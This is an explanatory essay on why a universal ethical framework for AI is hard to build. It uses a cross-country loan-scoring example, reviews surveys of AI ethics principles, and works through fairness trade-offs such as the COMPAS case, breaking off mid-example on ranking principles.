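# Why a universal ethical framework for AI is hard to build: many principles, different cultures and biased judgement

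## What would count as a universal ethical framework for AI?

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The term also covers the norms on the subject that governments, companies, professional associations and international organisations have published, now in hundreds of documents. Most of these documents list a few general requirements, such as that AI should be fair, that it should respect privacy and that someone should answer for what it does. A universal ethical framework for AI would be a single standard that a regulator in Nairobi, a bank in Frankfurt and a software firm in California would all use to decide cases. No existing list has become that standard. Whether one is possible depends a good deal on what "framework" and "universal" require, and people who argue about it often mean different things by both words.

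### Principles, frameworks and law

A principle is a general moral requirement on AI, such as fairness or privacy. It does not by itself settle particular cases, since a developer can accept that AI should be fair without knowing whether a given system is. A principle set is the list of principles that one document or organisation adopts. A guideline is meant to be more specific than a principle, such as advice to test a system for bias before release, but in practice the two labels overlap. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, complained that the ethics initiatives of the time had mostly produced vague principles and few specific recommendations.

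An ethical framework needs more than a list of principles. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (Hogenhout, 2021) recommended that the UN combine its principles with technical standards, assessment methods, tools, and a policy on how staff apply them. The UN can instruct its own staff, but a framework for many societies has no such chain of command. A universal framework in the full sense is therefore one set of principles that societies accept and apply, with shared meanings, so that "fair" requires the same thing of everyone, and a way to resolve conflicts between principles. A document signed by most of the world's governments may still not meet this definition.

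A worldwide legal code for AI would not automatically be a worldwide ethics, because a law can require things that no moral principle requires, and the reverse. Binding law, such as the European Union's AI Act, creates legal obligations. Soft law consists of published norms that are not legally binding, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. *How soft law is used in AI governance*, from the American think tank Brookings, defines soft law by the "substantial expectations" it creates, which governments cannot directly enforce, and lists recommendations, private standards and best practices among its forms. Soft law can become binding law. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency and accountability to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group drew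 up in 2019.

### Three meanings of "universal"

A principle might be universal because it is valid for everyone, because everyone accepts it, or because people apply it everywhere.

Whether an ethical framework is universally valid is a philosophical question. Moral objectivists hold that moral judgements are ordinarily true or false "in an absolute or universal sense", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004). On that view, the principle that lenders must not turn people away because of their race could be valid even in a country where most people rejected it. Acceptance depends on people's opinions, which surveys can measure, while application depends on what companies build and what regulators check.

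An ethical framework can be universally valid, accepted or applied, and none of these guarantees the others. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, follows the political philosopher John Rawls in holding that reasonable people will continue to have different beliefs about value. He argues that even someone who discovered the true moral theory would therefore have no reliable way of persuading everybody else. A government can also endorse a principle without acting on it. And a company with a large enough share of the market can spread its home country's rules to every place where its product runs, without anyone there having agreed to them. Technology probably produces this kind of universality most easily, and it is the kind that critics of global ethics fear.

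Descriptive relativism is the factual claim that societies hold different moral views, so it bears on whether a framework could be universal in the sense of being accepted by everyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* notes that hardly anyone defends the extreme version, on which no value is common to every culture, while the weakest version denies only that all cultures share the same moral outlook. Normative relativism is the claim that moral standards are valid only within the society that holds them, so it bears on whether a framework could be valid for everyone. If it were true, a principle could be valid for everyone only if every society held it.

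The terminology is unsettled, so readers have to check which claim a term stands for in each text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the claim about validity "metaethical" relativism, and Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, reserves "normative relativism" for a further doctrine, that it is wrong to judge or interfere with the moral practices of others.

### One loan-scoring system, several countries

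Suppose a company sells lenders in several countries the same AI system for scoring loan applicants. The system turns data about each applicant into a number, and the lender approves or refuses the loan largely based on that number.

Such businesses exist. In *Cracking the Credit Code*, a report for the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, Singhal and ElShazly (2026) mapped 448 firms that score borrowers with unconventional data and found that 60 percent offer scoring and lending software to financial partners. One firm in the report, Eshandi in Zambia, automatically approves its smallest loans when a score computed from mobile-money records (payments made through a phone account) exceeds 0.9. *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes app-based lenders "in Africa and beyond" that score people from their phone bills,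 text messages and payment history. The data behind such products can also cross borders. *Risk, Data, Alignment*, a study of credit scoring in Nairobi by Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), cites a phone-based credit product that researchers deployed in one East African country using data from another, because the new market had no suitable data.

The company first has to decide what data to use. Nearly 1.3 billion adults have no bank account, according to Singhal and ElShazly, and far more lack the credit history that a conventional score requires. Lenders can instead use call frequency, airtime top-ups, location and social media connections. This data can open credit to people whom banks have ignored, but collecting it is intrusive. In Kenya, where 32 percent of adults borrow from mobile-money providers, digital lenders have been accused of violating privacy and publicly shaming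 debtors. Lenders do not always need more data. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite a study in Rwanda in which airtime top-ups alone gave results comparable to those from a much wider set of customer data.

The company must also decide what to explain to the people it causes lenders to reject. American law has required lenders to explain credit decisions since the 1970s. The EU's data protection regulation has provisions that many read as a right to explanation, and these have influenced data protection statutes in African countries such as Kenya and Nigeria. Yet *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reviews the European and African rules and finds that none sets a specific standard for how interpretable a credit decision must be, so the company may not know what would count as an explanation.

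Then there is fair treatment. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) lists three main criteria in credit scoring, which are easiest to see with women and men as the groups:

- Independence requires that scores do not vary with sex, so that women and men win approval at the same rate.
- Separation requires that women and men who would in fact repay have the same chance of approval, and likewise those who would default.
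- Sufficiency requires that a given score mean the same likelihood of repayment for a woman as for a man.

The choice between definitions of fairness affects real applicants. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) reports a benchmark on credit data in which different definitions led to markedly different profits and levels of inclusion. Singhal and ElShazly found that developers rarely use gender as a predictive variable, so many firms seem to avoid the question by leaving sex out of the model. But other data can still indicate an applicant's sex, much as a neighbourhood can reveal their likely ethnicity.

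### Four levels of agreement

Suppose regulators, lenders and borrowers' groups from all these countries meet to settle the ethics of the system. They could agree at any of four levels.

- On the words: everyone signs a statement that credit scoring must be fair, transparent and respectful of privacy.
- On what the words mean: everyone accepts that "fair" means an equal chance of approval for women and men who would repay, and that "transparent" means giving each rejected applicant the main reasons in writing.
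- On which principle prevails in a conflict: location data would let the system approve some people with no credit history, at a cost to their privacy, and everyone gives the same answer on which consideration counts for more.
- On what to do in a case: a market trader has no bank account, her phone records suggest a steady income, and everyone agrees that the lender should use those records and approve her loan.

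People can agree on the wording of an ethical principle but disagree about what it means. Mittelstadt describes fairness and dignity as "essentially contested concepts", which people interpret through their own political and philosophical beliefs and can interpret differently without being confused or insincere. In Gabriel's example, two parties may both want AI to be fair, but one thinks fairness concerns only the process (no harmful bias in the scoring), while the other thinks it also covers outcomes, including who benefits from the technology and who loses. They would want different systems even though they endorse the same principle.

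Agreeing on what principles mean does not rank them. The group can define privacy and fairness exactly and still not know how much of one to give up for the other, and Mittelstadt points out that no universally accepted hierarchy of principles exists to settle this. Even with a ranking, somebody has to judge the facts. Two people who both put privacy above wider lending, except where the intrusion is trivial, may disagree about whether reading a trader's call records is trivial when her only other source of credit is a moneylender. Mittelstadt concludes that broad consensus on principles does not justify the norms and requirements that people later derive from them, so each step in the derivation needs its own defence.

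Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, observes that people who share a belief in racial equality disagree about affirmative action, but also that people with no theory in common often agree on a result. For example, some want to protect endangered species for nature's sake and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine, and both can support the same rule. Similarly, the delegates might all approve the trader's loan without ever agreeing on what fairness is. Evidence about one level of agreement is therefore weak evidence about the others. Counting the documents that contain the word "fairness" measures agreement on words, and a dispute over its definition does not show that the parties would decide many cases differently.

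### Why some people want a universal framework and others do not

Gabriel thinks that the obvious alternative, letting each society hold AI to its own principles of justice, works only up to a point, because some practices with wide local support are oppressive and decent societies with different moral views still come into conflict. He adds that advanced AI may be hard to divide into national versions, and compares it with the Internet, whose basic design still matters everywhere despite governments' efforts to localise it. The loan company will find it harder to change the assumptions that went into the model than to change its settings from country to country.

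A second worry is that firms will choose the laxest rules. If one country bans scoring from text messages and its neighbour allows it, the company can develop and sell the product next door, and a government that wants the investment has a reason to relax its own ban. *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) describes a similar pressure on states, which may put their own interests ahead of collective ethical standards when there is no global authority. It also notes that places face similar problems. AI can reproduce or worsen discrimination anywhere, for example, though the groups that suffer it differ. Some dangers are also shared between countries, and no state can protect itself from an AI arms race by regulating well at home.

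Those who think a universal framework undesirable mostly fear that it would reflect one particular group's values. Coeckelbergh reports the suspicion of "ethical imperialism", meaning that Western countries would impose their norms on others through technology and policy. People raised similar objections before AI. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American Anthropological Association told the UN's human rights commission in 1947 that values are relative to the culture they come from, and some saw the planned declaration of rights as a Western imposition. Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts from ten countries for *Lost in Translation* and proposed plural governance instead of values that everyone must apply uniformly.

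This objection is strong against a framework that people apply without having accepted it, and much weaker against one they have accepted freely. Another objection applies even when people accept the framework freely. Tech Policy Press' *AI safety requires pluralism not a single moral operating system* takes it from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that there are many goods, such as freedom and equality, that they often can't be reconciled, and that attempts to enforce a single moral framework end in coercion. Unlike a relativist, Berlin thought the conflict was among real goods. If so, people would lose something valuable under any ranking of principles, however widely they endorsed it.

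People who doubt that a universal ethical framework for AI can be built usually name five obstacles, and the loan company could expect to face all of them. Organisations have adopted competing sets of principles, so the company must choose which to follow. Its customers live in societies with different moral views. The people who judge its system are subject to cognitive bias, which means their judgement is systematically influenced by things that should not affect it, such as the wording of a question. Laws differ across its markets. The technology also changes quickly, so rules written for one version of the product may not suit the next.

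## How many sets of AI ethics principles are there, and how far do they agree?

Nobody knows exactly how many sets of AI ethics principles exist. No central register lists them, and researchers disagree about what to count. Some include general reports and policy strategies, while others include only documents that make recommendations about AI specifically. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten reviews of the field, the largest of which covered 200 documents. The true total must be higher, because that review included only documents in languages its researchers could read.

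Most of the 200 sets of principles reviewed in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) appeared within three years, with 129 dating from 2017–2019 and 61 of those from 2018 alone. Jessica Fjeld, who led a survey at Harvard, recalled in an interview with her research centre that in early 2018 she felt she was hearing about a new set every other day (Berkman Klein Center, *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, 2020). Writers on AI ethics still rely on counts from those years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, cites a 2019 survey of 84 documents.

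### What the surveys found

In their 2019 survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena sorted the ethical content of 84 documents under eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and non-maleficence (not causing harm) in 60 each, privacy in 47, and solidarity, the least common, in 6. Avoiding harm came up more often than doing good, which Jobin and colleagues attributed partly to negativity bias, the human tendency to give bad things more weight.

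Larger surveys found a similar pattern. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), a report for a Council of Europe committee, covered 116 documents. Transparency was again the most common principle (101 documents) and solidarity the least common (10). No principle appeared in every document, as before. Corrêa and colleagues identified 17 principles in 200 documents from 37 countries, and transparency was the most common there too.

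Two smaller surveys concentrated on prominent documents. Thilo Hagendorff (2020) compared about twenty and singled out accountability, privacy and fairness. Fjeld and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, compared 36 and grouped their contents into eight themes, one of which, fairness and non-discrimination, appeared in every document. Jobin, by contrast, found no principle that appeared in every document. The choice of documents probably explains some of this difference, but so does the way researchers count the principles in them.

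### How a survey turns documents into counts

To find sets of AI ethics principles, Jobin and colleagues started from four web pages that collected links. They then searched Google for six phrases such as "AI principles", checked the first 200 results, and followed up the references in the documents they found. They kept only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

The next step was coding, which means labelling each relevant passage with a short description of its content. One researcher attached 3,457 labels to passages in the 84 documents, and 1,180 of these labels concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted those 1,180 into thirteen categories and merged two into others, which left eleven.

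Grouping different principles under one heading can make documents seem to agree more than they do. "Justice and fairness" combines sixteen labels, including non-bias, equality, diversity, accessibility, remedy and redress. Suppose one set of principles requires lenders only to test their scoring system for bias, and another requires them only to compensate people whom they wrongly refused. Both would count towards the 68, although a lender could meet either requirement while ignoring the other. Separate headings for bias and redress would have produced two lower numbers and made the documents appear to agree less. The privacy heading covers little else, and the dignity heading covers only dignity, which may partly explain why they rank lower. The number of labels does not fully explain the ranking, however, since "freedom and autonomy" combines seven and still appears in only 34 documents.

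Later surveys also built on earlier categories. Ienca and Vayena used the same eleven categories for their 116 documents, so their similar result is weak evidence that the categories were right. To compare regions, they also ran an automated search that counted a theme as present if a document contained even one matching keyword. They took the keywords from the 2019 labels, which include words as general as "protection" (for non-maleficence) and "choice" (for freedom). Corrêa and colleagues began with a list from earlier surveys and added a principle only if it came up more than ten times and did not fit under an existing heading. They admit that defining the categories was subjective. One team member made the final classification of all 200 documents, which kept the decisions consistent but made the results depend heavily on one person's reading.

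The broad pattern is probably still real. Transparency, fairness, privacy and some form of accountability come near the top of most surveys, and solidarity comes near the bottom whenever researchers list it separately. This is good evidence of which subjects organisations think they have to mention, but it does little to show that they mean the same thing by them.

### The same word in different documents

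Fairness has at least two different definitions in the documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected. In a policy paper from the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, it means that AI provides socio-economic opportunities for everyone. In a set of principles from New Zealand, it means that AI systems do not unjustly harm people. If the loan company sold its scoring system only to lenders in cities, rural applicants would gain no new opportunities. The company would then fall short of the Internet Society's definition, but it might meet the New Zealand one.

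Documents also differ on who is accountable. Most make developers accountable for their systems, but some, such as *The Ethics of Code* from the British software company Sage, extend this to users and even to algorithms. Jobin and colleagues note that others insist only humans can be ultimately responsible. The difference matters because a market trader wrongly refused a loan can demand compensation from a developer but not from an algorithm.

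Definitions of transparency that look alike can require different things in practice. The ARCC framework's definition includes audits of algorithms and an individual right to know what a system is for and how it works. *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence* includes neither, but requires developers to adapt their explanations to each audience, from regulators to consumers. A lender that explained its refusals in plain language but allowed no audits of its system would come closer to meeting the guide's definition than ARCC's.

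Some of these differences may come from different moral traditions, but many are between kinds of organisation. Ienca and Vayena found that companies tend to reduce transparency to technical methods for making a model's outputs understandable, while data protection authorities emphasise audits. A bank and a regulator in the same city can therefore agree that AI should be transparent but want different measures. Jobin and colleagues also found a contradiction about trust. Many documents call for more public trust in AI, while one warns against trusting it too much.

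Apparent differences also need checking, because they can be smaller than they look. Corrêa and colleagues take an example about privacy from Fjeld's survey. They read a 2018 Chinese white paper as allowing AI to gather more information about people than those people consented to, and an Indian government discussion paper as calling for the public to understand enough to give effective consent. But Fjeld and colleagues quote the Chinese passage as a call for regulation. If they are right, both documents treat the lack of real consent as a problem and differ only on the remedy, which is regulation in the Chinese paper and public awareness in the Indian one.

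### Why organisations keep writing new sets

Organisations write principles for different readers. Of the 84 documents in the 2019 survey, 24 addressed the issuer's own staff, members or sector, and another 10 addressed the public sector. The survey includes a statement by radiologists' societies, a German ministry's report on automated driving, a list from an international federation of trade unions and the commitments of a Finnish financial group. A union federation has reason to discuss job losses at length, and a financial group has reason to discuss customer data. Some of these separate sets of principles are therefore harmless, like the separate professional codes of doctors and accountants.

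Ethics guidelines differ according to the type of organisation that issues them. In *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, Rudschies, Schneider and Simon compared 14 guidelines from public bodies, 14 from experts and 12 from companies, published between 2016 and 2019. Freedom appeared in 71 percent of the public bodies' guidelines, 64 percent of the experts' and none of the companies'. Half of the public bodies' guidelines included a way for people to contest decisions, compared with one of the 12 from companies. Companies favoured principles that the law already imposed, such as privacy, or that engineers could satisfy by technical means. Rudschies and colleagues suggest that companies may be reluctant to accept further restrictions that conflict with their interests.

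Twelve documents are a small sample, and the finding that no company mentioned freedom depends on how one codes them. Five of the companies endorsed human rights in general, which include freedom. Rudschies and colleagues did not count the principles of Unity, a software company, as mentioning freedom, but Jobin and colleagues cite the same principles for freedom of expression. The gap on contesting decisions is smaller but matters more to a loan applicant.

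Critics also make the stronger charge of ethics washing, which means professing a superficial or misleading commitment to ethics while doing nothing substantial about it. The motive would often be to keep regulators away. Ienca and Vayena warn that companies have a conflict of interest when they regulate themselves, and may promote self-regulation to avoid binding law. Having many sets of principles to choose from makes ethics washing easier. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, describe the worst outcome as a "market for principles" in which organisations shop for whichever set appeals to them. The loan company could adopt a set that covers privacy, which the law already requires in many of its markets, but leaves out any right to challenge a score. It could then truthfully advertise that it follows recognised ethical principles.

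Surveys of documents cannot show how common ethics washing is, because the charge concerns what organisations do after publishing. A vague statement might come from a cynical company or from a sincere one that has not yet worked out the details. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) says that commercial developers have weak reasons to implement voluntary frameworks. It also finds little evidence that the documents have changed how anyone designs AI, but relies on Mittelstadt's 2019 paper for that finding. Governments also prefer soft law, even though they have the power to make binding rules. Corrêa and colleagues found that only about 19 percent of the documents from government institutions proposed legally binding rules.

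### Where the authors come from

Organisations in the United States and the United Kingdom wrote about 40 percent of the documents in each of the three largest surveys discussed here (34 of 84, 47 of 116 and 82 of 200). The surveys overlap, so their findings are not independent, but the proportion stayed at about 40 percent even when the sample more than doubled. The two smaller samples included no documents from African or South American countries, except through international organisations. Of the 200 documents in the largest sample, 7 came from Latin America, 11 from China and 1 from India.

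Researchers' search methods exaggerate the imbalance. A team that reads only European languages will miss a guideline in Chinese or Swahili. A team that searches only for guidelines will also miss ethical debate that takes other forms. Corrêa and colleagues point to African scholarship on AI ethics and to data protection laws in 17 of the African Union's 55 member states. They conclude that there is probably a lively discussion in places their survey did not reach.

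The surveys are also old, and many more governments now take part than the counts from 2019 and 2020 would suggest. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions on evidence up to September 2025, and 126 of the governments showed some commitment to responsible AI. But the index measures governments' commitments, and a government can commit to principles that others wrote. If regulators in Zambia and Kenya hold the loan company to a list drafted in Brussels, more countries are applying the list without having helped to write it.

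### Can anyone extract a core list?

Floridi and Cowls tried to reduce the number of principles by combining them. They took six prominent documents, including one from a British parliamentary committee and one from an international engineering association, and found 47 principles in them. They argue that all 47 fit under five headings. Four come from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. They added explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for how it works. In their own table, four of the six documents cover all five headings, one covers four and one covers three. They propose this framework as a basis for laws, technical standards and best practices.

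The 47 principles fit so well partly because the headings are very broad. Almost any moral requirement on a technology amounts to doing good (beneficence) or avoiding harm (non-maleficence), so a list with both headings could cover nearly anything. Floridi and Cowls put privacy under non-maleficence and the environment under beneficence. They acknowledge that the documents often use similar terms to mean different things.

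The later success of the five principles is also weaker confirmation than it looks. All five appear in the 2019 guidelines of the EU's expert group and in the OECD's recommendation, which 42 countries had adopted. But Floridi sat on the EU group, and he and Cowls report that its guidelines largely adopted their framework and then influenced the OECD. This shows that the principles were accepted, but not that people in different places reached them independently.

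Other reviewers used different documents and arrived at different lists. The table shows six of the ten lists that Papademas and colleagues compared, including one by Franzke (2022).

| Review | Documents | Core list |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Cowls | 6 | beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice, explicability |
| Hagendorff | 22 | accountability, privacy, fairness |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | accountability, privacy, fairness, safety, transparency, human control, professional responsibility, human values |
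| Franzke | 70 | transparency, privacy, accountability, safety |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | transparency, fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, privacy |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | transparency, reliability and safety, fairness, privacy, accountability, freedom and autonomy |

Some of the disagreement is only about labels, since "safety" and "non-maleficence" overlap, but some is about substance. Autonomy is one of Floridi and Cowls's five principles, yet Rudschies and colleagues found it in only 35 percent of the guidelines they reviewed. Privacy, which is not listed separately among the five, appeared in 87.5 percent. Reviewers also bring in principles of their own. In one of the ten reviews, they chose the four principles before reading the documents. In another, they added sustainability, dignity and solidarity, although none of the studies they covered explicitly mentioned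 these principles.

Combining the reviews does not remove these problems. Papademas and colleagues took the seven most frequent headings from the ten reviews and found that they closely matched the EU expert group's seven requirements. But the EU guidelines are among the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues counted, so the comparison is partly between the EU text and itself. The reviews also overlap, since all six of Floridi and Cowls's sources are among the same 84 documents. Later papers can also report the same findings differently. Corrêa and colleagues say that each of Hagendorff's three principles appears in 77 percent of his documents, while Rudschies and colleagues say at least 90 percent, perhaps because they used different versions of his paper.

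Every such list reflects where its documents came from. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that their six documents came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies, and that the framework would benefit from other perspectives. Rudschies and colleagues object to the method itself, because how often a principle appears does not show how much it matters. In their sample, freedom falls just short of a majority, at 47.5 percent, because no company guideline counted as mentioning it. A core list drawn up by majority would therefore leave freedom out.

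Fairness comes closest to appearing in every review, whatever the method. All ten reviews except Franzke's include fairness or justice in their core lists. Jobin and colleagues also combined more labels under fairness than under any other heading.

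## Why does agreement on principles not settle what to do?

Suppose everyone who regulates, sells or uses the loan-scoring system accepted the principles of fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. The company's engineers would still not know whether the system may read call records, or how many reliable borrowers it may wrongly refuse. Somebody has to turn each principle into a requirement precise enough to check (specification) and decide how much each principle counts when it conflicts with another (weighting). People who accept the same principles can disagree about both.

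### Specification and weighting

Both ideas come from medical ethics, where weighting is usually called balancing. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress built the field's best-known approach, principlism, on autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. They treat each principle as binding unless a stronger consideration overrides it.

*Compassionate Principlism* (Braus, 2024) repeats Beauchamp and Childress's standard examples. "Respect autonomy" gives a doctor little guidance about a patient who can no longer make decisions. Beauchamp and Childress make the principle more specific by telling doctors to follow the instructions the patient left while still competent. Their example of weighting is a physician who has promised to take her son to the library but has a patient who needs her to stay late. She considers how urgent each need is, whether the library can wait and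 whether a colleague could take over. If the patient would probably die without her, she should stay.

The philosopher Henry Richardson set three conditions, which Furlan explains in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, for a precise rule to count as a specification of a general principle. Anything that satisfies the rule must also satisfy the principle. The rule must add content, such as who must do what and by what means, and not just create an exception. The added content must be relevant to the principle.

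Richardson's conditions still leave a choice. The principle that lenders must respect privacy could be specified as a rule to use only data that the applicant has agreed to share, or as a rule to use no data about anyone except the applicant. Both rules seem to meet the conditions, and the principle does not determine which is right. For example, a lender could use a market trader's call records with her consent under the first rule but not under the second, because the records also reveal whom she called.

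Richardson hoped that specifying principles would often remove the need to weight them. When a patient refuses a beneficial treatment, for example, autonomy seems to conflict with beneficence. Adding clauses about whether the patient is competent, and how large and certain the benefit is, may show that the two principles are compatible in that case. Furlan reports the objection that whoever writes the clauses must already have decided which principle should give way. If regulators specify privacy as protection for "data that the score does not need", they have put wider lending ahead of privacy without openly comparing the two.

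Furlan also defends the view that no finite set of rules can capture every morally relevant difference between cases. Even the most carefully drafted code will eventually face a case in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. This would be a serious problem for a framework meant to work without human judgement, but it is a much smaller one for a framework that courts or regulators can interpret, since ordinary law has the same limitation.

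Applying a principle also requires choosing how to measure compliance with it. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, examined the guidance that American and Australian defence bodies have written for applying their AI principles. One American document has staff check whether they have "clearly defined tasks", but gives no criteria for a good answer. Such guidance leaves difficult ethical judgements to people who may have no training in ethics. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that different metrics produce different kinds of compliance, and that purely quantitative ones are likely to produce superficial compliance. For example, a lender could measure transparency by how many letters of explanation it sends or by how many applicants understand them, and it would write different letters in each case.

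The more specific a principle is, the fewer people often accept it. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, observe that nearly everyone can endorse AI "for the benefit of humanity" because the phrase commits them to almost nothing. Some companies have promised not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. That promise is precise enough to hold them to, but it covers only one sector and many people reject it. However, as Sunstein observed, people with different theories sometimes agree on a specific rule.

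### Conflicts between principles

Transparency can conflict with security. If the company published exactly how its system turns phone data into a score, applicants could find mistakes, but fraudsters could also create phone records that earn a high score. Kurshan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Current and Emerging Challenges of Developing Fair and Ethical AI*, report that many financial models become less effective after even limited disclosure, and that criminals quickly find ways round fraud detection. They add that intellectual property and fear of liability seem to explain much of the industry's secrecy. A regulator therefore can't assume that security is a company's real reason for secrecy.

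The company could show the whole model to an independent auditor and give each rejected applicant only the main reasons. This would reduce the conflict without removing it, because someone who collected enough of these explanations could work out part of the model.

Privacy can conflict with checking for discrimination. To find out whether a lending system refuses one ethnic group more often than another, someone has to know or estimate the applicants' ethnicity. A company that protects privacy by never recording ethnicity makes this test much harder, and its system can still discriminate because other data can indicate ethnicity. In a country with a history of ethnic violence, a list of borrowers by ethnicity might be dangerous in itself, so regulators there could reasonably decide differently from regulators elsewhere.

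Part of this conflict is mathematical. Kurshan and colleagues cite a result that a system cannot achieve exact fairness under differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to calculations so that the output reveals very little about any one person. The result does not rule out systems that are approximately fair.

Other conflicts may depend on current technology. A committee of Britain's House of Lords declared it unacceptable to use AI that substantially affects someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues object that some systems diagnose disease more accurately than doctors but can't provide such an explanation, and that patients might reasonably prefer the accurate diagnosis. But Kurshan and colleagues mention research disputing that accuracy and explainability are inherently opposed. If that research is right, better methods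 could remove the conflict, which agreeing on how to weigh the two principles would not do.

### How fairness can conflict with itself

A single principle, such as fairness, can also contain a conflict. Some American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica concluded that one such system, COMPAS, was biased against Black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Its maker replied that Black and white defendants labelled high-risk were equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were correct and that the first followed from the second because the two groups reoffended at different rates.

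Her argument uses this identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The terms are easiest to follow for a loan system that flags the applicants it expects to default, whom the lender then refuses:

- p, the prevalence or base rate, is the share of a group's applicants who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applicants who would in fact default.
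- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the system fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good payers whom the system wrongly flags.

The identity follows from counting people. Out of N applicants, pN would default, and the system flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every defaulter it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV good payers. Multiplying these two numbers gives the number of good payers flagged, and dividing that by the total number of good payers, (1 − p)N, gives the FPR. The identity doesn't depend on how the system works, so it also holds for a human loan officer.

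Suppose that two groups of 1,000 people each apply for loans. Half of Group A would default, compared with 20 percent of Group B. The system has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups, so in each group, 80 percent of the people it flags would default, and it flags 80 percent of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
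| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Good payers wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of good payers wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

A good payer in Group A is four times as likely to be refused as a good payer in Group B, so Group A can truthfully say that its reliable members are treated worse. The company is also right that a flag means the same thing in both groups.

The company could make the last row equal, but only by making something else unequal. It could flag 160 good payers in Group B instead of 40, bringing both groups' rates to 20 percent. Then only half of the people flagged in Group B would default, compared with 80 percent in Group A, and 120 more good payers would lose their loans without anyone in Group A gaining. Or it could keep the PPV at 0.8 and lower Group A's rate to 5 percent. The identity then requires an FNR of 0.8 in Group A, so the system would flag only 100 of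 the 500 defaulters. The lender would make 400 bad loans to Group A instead of 100, leaving many of those borrowers with debts they could not repay.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for systems that give each person a probability instead of a simple flag. It concerns three conditions. First, the probabilities must be accurate within each group, so that about 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 default, whichever group they belong to. Second, people who would default must have the same average score in both groups. Third, people who would repay must also have the same average score in both groups. A system can meet all three conditions only if the groups default at the same rate or the system predicts perfectly. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those two cases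 is close to true.

The theorem still applies when ethnicity or sex is left out of the model, because the scoring rule that Kleinberg and colleagues analyse has no access to the person's group.

The conflict therefore disappears when both groups default at the same rate or when the system makes no mistakes. With simple flags, it also disappears if the system never flags a good payer, since PPV is then 1 and FPR is zero in both groups. Lenders can rarely count on any of these conditions. In the data Chouldechova analysed from one Florida county, 51 percent of Black defendants reoffended within two years, compared with 39 percent of white defendants.

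In all other cases, people have to choose which inequality to accept, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". She also notes that some risk scores are used to direct help towards high-risk people instead of punishing them, which suggests that the choice should depend on how the flag is used. If flagged people are refused a loan, good payers in Group A have a strong complaint about their higher error rate. If flagged people get free financial advice and a smaller first loan, a wrong flag harms good payers less, and it may matter more that a flag is equally reliable for everyone.

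The identity also takes the default rates as given, although they often depend partly on how people have been treated. If lenders have charged Group A higher interest for years, they have caused some of its defaults. A government could try to reduce the gap in default rates instead of arguing about how to divide the errors.

Different ideas of fairness can also conflict. Kurshan and colleagues describe a dispute between people who think a credit decision is fair if it would have been the same had the applicant belonged to another group, and people who think AI should compensate for existing social inequalities. In the long run, compensation can harm the people it is meant to help, for example if they receive loans they can't repay and their credit records suffer.

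These conflicts can all arise within a single culture. The arithmetic is the same everywhere, so even a bank with one set of values would have to choose between measures of fairness. The arithmetic doesn't rule out a universal framework, because all the countries involved could adopt the same measure. But the framework would have to name that measure. If it required only "fairness", each company would decide which measure to use.

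### Why rankings may not combine

One way to settle conflicts in advance would be to rank the principles. But a group whose members each have a perfectly consistent ranking may have no consistent ranking as a group. Suppose that three parties are negotiating the rules for the loan system, and each ranks privacy (P), safety (S) and transparency (T):

- The data protection authority ranks them P, S, T.
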